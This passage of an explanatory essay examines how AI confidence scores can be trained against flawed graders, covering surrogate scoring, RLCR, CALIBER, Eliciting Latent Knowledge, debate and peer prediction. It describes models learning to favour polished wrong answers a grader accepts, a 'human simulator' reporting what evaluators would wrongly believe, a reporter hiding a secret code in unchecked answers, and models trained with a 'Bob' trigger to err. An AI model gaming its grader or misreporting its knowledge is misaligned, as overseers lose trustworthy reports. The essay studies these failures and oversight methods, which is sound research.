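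g(1 − r)² + (1 − g)r² = (r − g)² + g(1 − g).

The report affects only the first term on the right, so the penalty is smallest when r = g. Whether the answer is true matters only through its effect on g.

The grader from the pneumonia example accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. If an answer has probability q of being correct, then

g = 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q.

A model that is 5% sure of its answer therefore minimizes its average penalty by reporting 0.43. Reporting 0.05 would add 0.14 to that penalty. The best scores to report all lie between 0.40 and 0.90, so a doctor would never see a low score, even next to an answer that is almost certainly wrong. Like the earlier score of 0.57, these scores would pass a calibration test that used the same grader.

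### Converting the report back

If the grader's error rates are the same for every answer, a developer can apply the earlier correction for known error rates to each report and recover the probability that the answer is correct: q = (r − 0.4)/0.5. As before, the division magnifies any error.

The developer can also correct the reward instead of the report. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to score a report against a noisy label so that, on average, it gets the same score as it would against the truth. For this grader and a squared penalty, the correction amounts to replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 1.2 for accepted answers and −0.8 for rejected ones. The average label is then 1.2g − 0.8(1 − g), which equals q, so the best report is q. But the new labels are twice as far apart, which makes the training signal noisier.

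Both corrections fail when the grader's errors depend on how an answer is written. Suppose half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are written in a polished style that the grader accepts more often. The grader can still accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones overall.

| Style | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Chance of being correct when the report is 0.60 |
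|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Polished | 95% | 60% | 0 |
| Both, using the average rates | 90% | 40% | 0.40 |

A report of 0.60 can thus accompany an answer that is probably right or one that is certainly wrong, and the standard conversion gives 0.40 for both. Converting each style separately would work here because there are only two. Real persuasiveness doesn't divide neatly into styles, and training can lead a model to use persuasive features that the developer never thought to measure.

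### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Training only for accurate confidence could produce the always-wrong model described earlier, which reports 0% every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

label − (r − label)².

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. Its best policy is provably to give the answer most likely to be correct and report that answer's true chance of being correct. If that chance is p, an accurate report earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so a likelier answer earns more. With a logarithmic penalty, a model can earn more by giving a wrong answer. An answer that is certainly wrong earns 0 when reported at 0% confidence, while one with a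 50% chance of being correct earns −0.19 on average even with the best report.

The proof applies to whatever the label records. If a grader supplies the label, p is the chance that the grader accepts the answer, and the reward favours answers the grader is likely to accept. With the style-sensitive grader above, a plain answer with a 50% chance of being correct has a 53% chance of acceptance and earns 0.28 on average. A polished answer with a 5% chance of being correct has a 62% chance of acceptance and earns 0.38. The best policy is to give the polished answer and report a confidence of 0.62.

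Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, on mathematics and on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They deleted some relevant paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the evidence. The reward mattered much more than the instructions. Prompting a model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on the paragraph questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with RLCR's calibration reward had an ECE of 0.03. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the RLCR model's average ECE was 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers.

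*CALIBER* applies the idea of a target proposition to training. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) have a model report its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. They train the first number to predict the share of several attempts at the question that succeed, and the second to predict whether this particular answer is correct (1) or not (0). To test whether this pairing matters, they also trained models with the two targets swapped. On three kinds of question outside the training data, models trained without the swap had a lower ECE in all six comparisons. On the mathematics questions used for training, the original pairing was much better for the 30B model but slightly worse for the 7B one.

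Models that use tools need a different balance between the two rewards. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that training a small model to search raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 0.88 to 0.95 on Natural Questions. Training it to run code lowered the figure from 0.97 to 0.87 on competition mathematics. They suggest that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it helps.

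When they applied RLCR's reward to the search model, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 22%. Under that reward, a correct answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, so a model that has settled on low confidence gains nothing by being right. The best policy is still the one in the proof, but training may never reach it. Xuan and colleagues therefore use

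- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − r)²] for a correct answer
- −β₂r² for a wrong one.

A correct answer now always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The best confidence to report equals the chance of being correct only if the two weights are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, the best report for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would be 0.67. With equal weights, the formula is RLCR's reward with less emphasis on confidence, apart from a change of scale. A version of RLCR with that reduced emphasis did nearly as well in the same test, with 44.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.31.

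The table compares each method with training for correctness alone.

| Method and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with confidence | ECE, correctness only | ECE, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, questions on paragraphs | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| CALIBER 7B, mathematics | 78.9% | 78.0% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| CALIBER 30B, mathematics | 83.3% | 81.7% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
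| Xuan and colleagues, 3B search model | 43.1% | 45.5% | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Calibration improves greatly, with little loss of accuracy. The CALIBER figures are somewhat too favorable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics questions to choose which stage of training to report. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, both CALIBER models were right only about 5% of the time, and ECE was still 0.30 for the 7B model and 0.40 for the 30B model.

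### How far the tests go beyond checkable answers

All three methods learn from questions with a stored answer. RLCR's labels for the paragraph questions came from exact match, the grader that rejected 42% of correct answers in Feng and colleagues' audit. If a grader rejected correct answers at that rate and never accepted a wrong one, the best confidence to report for an answer with probability q of being right would be 0.58q, or only 58% for an answer certain to be right. CALIBER's labels come mainly from checks on numerical answers. An AI judge grades CALIBER's trivia and SimpleQA answers, but only in testing.

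Xuan and colleagues say that their evaluation focuses on short answers and mathematics, and leave long reports and open-ended planning to future work. LoVeC and CURE do train on long text, but with labels from automatic fact-checkers. The good results in the table therefore don't show that the same rewards would work for medical advice or an answer marked against a rubric, where a poor answer can more easily get a high grade.

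A direct test would be to train one model on a flawed grader's verdicts and another on careful labels, then compare their confidence on answers the grader misgrades. If the first model had learned to predict the grader, it would be more confident than the second in wrong answers that the grader tends to accept.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, has a well-known version of the same problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict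 that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering internally.

The developers could add a "reporter", a part of the system that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on human answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their argument that training may produce the simulator goes as follows:

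1. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand.
2. In those situations, the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so the training data can't separate them.
3. If people make systematic mistakes in the training data, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistakes.
4. In situations that people don't understand, the simulator says what they would wrongly believe.

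The formula for the squared penalty quantifies the third step. A model that reports q instead of g incurs an extra penalty of (g − q)² on average, which is the 0.14 in the pneumonia example. With a perfect grader, g equals q and the extra penalty is zero, but the second step still applies.

A confidence score has the same two readings. Suppose a model has learned from many papers that a famous pneumonia trial is unreliable, but the pharmacists who grade its answers still trust the trial. For a claim based on that trial, a translator might report 0.2 and a simulator 0.9.

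*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the simulator may be easier to learn, because it can be much simpler to reason as a person would than to find the right way to extract answers from the predictor. A model could therefore learn the simulator without trying to please anyone.

Christiano and colleagues think mistakes in the training data are probably easier to deal with than the tie between the two reporters. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is worse than an alternative, and labelling a small set of examples with extreme care. They would also train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

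The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to break it and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main ones. One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI system do a task, since true information should be useful. But when people can't check the answers to some questions, the reporter could use those answers as a secret code. Another idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

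By ARC's own standard, a counterexample only has to show that a method could fail for some conceivable model, so these don't show that a method would fail for a real one. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a combination of imperfect methods would work in straightforward cases, though they expected it to break down for sufficiently large models.

Experiments give some support to that hope. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong. So a model can represent the truth while outputting something else, and researchers can sometimes detect this. But the researchers deliberately created these errors and could check the classifiers against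 known answers. For a claim that nobody can check, they would have no known answer to show whether a classifier had detected the truth or what people believe.

The third step of the argument is the most pressing for training on confidence today, because it requires only a grader whose mistakes a model can predict, not superhuman ability.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to reduce the dependence on a grader is to have two models argue until only a small question remains for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a version in which one of the models reports probabilities. It works as follows:

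1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the argument into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Together they imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability has moved in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the change and the estimator loses the same amount. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses and the estimator gains.
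5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two models repeat the process until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

For example, the estimator might give 0.6 to "corticosteroids reduce deaths from pneumonia". The prover marks this as too low and breaks the claim into statements about particular trials. If the estimator's probabilities for those statements imply 0.8 for the original claim, the prover gains 0.2 times a weight that grows in later rounds. The estimator therefore does best when its probabilities are consistent with each other and with the final human verdict.

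This design addresses a weakness of older debate methods, in which a critic had to find the flaw in an argument. For example, a dishonest prover might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows the prover and the critic that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The critic is certain that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it loses.

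In a simplified case where exactly one range contains a factor, an estimator can give each of the ten statements a 90% chance of being true and still give zero probability to all ten being true, without knowing which one is false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't profit on average from disputing any of the ten probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. An estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with limited extra computation, even if the argument is unstable. An argument is stable if small chances of error in the subclaims can't add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion. Stability is measured by a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a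 ρ% chance of being wrong.

This condition is demanding for long answers. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because their errors might never coincide. With two levels of subclaims, the proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 0.001, which would be hard to detect in noisy training. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, for ten subclaims at each level. These are worst-case figures, so results may be better in practice. The paper's contribution is theoretical, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

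The method still needs a trusted verdict at the end of each debate, and the proof assumes that the human judge is always right about the small question that remains. If style can sway the judge on that question, the original problem returns on a smaller scale. The estimator's probabilities also only have to be good enough that the prover can't exploit them, so they may be far from the truth if the prover is weak.

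### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores each report by comparing it with reports from others, so it needs no verdict on any individual claim. If it rewarded simple agreement, everyone could earn full marks by calling every claim true. Liu and Chen instead treat another participant's report as a noisy label, estimate its error rates and apply the same correction as for a grader whose error rates are known.

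The error rates can be estimated without knowing which claims are true. Suppose three participants judge every claim, each accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and 60% of the claims are true. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Participants who accept a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A given participant | 70% |
| Two given participants | 55% |
| All three | 46.3% |

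Liu and Chen can calculate the two acceptance rates and the share of true claims from these three figures if they also know whether true or false claims are more common. Without that information, the solution with "true" and "false" swapped fits equally well.

In older forms of peer prediction, honesty is the best strategy only if the other participants are honest too. Participants may settle on another shared strategy instead, and Liu and Chen cite experiments in which this happened more often than honest reporting. In their method, honesty is best whatever the others do, if there are enough tasks and participants and each participant uses the same strategy throughout. They tested it on seven sets of human judgments and on data from a forecasting competition, and its scores were close to those calculated from the true outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the approach to forecasts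 of whether published studies will replicate, because researchers can repeat only a small fraction of the studies.

Those tests used human participants. Language models are a harder case because the method assumes that, among true claims and among false ones, one participant's error doesn't make another's more likely. Models trained on much the same text often share misconceptions. If three models always gave the same verdict, all three figures in the table would be equal, and the calculation would give each model an error rate of zero. Scoring a fourth model this way would then reward it for confidently repeating their errors. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, but checking a random sample of their claims against outside evidence could.
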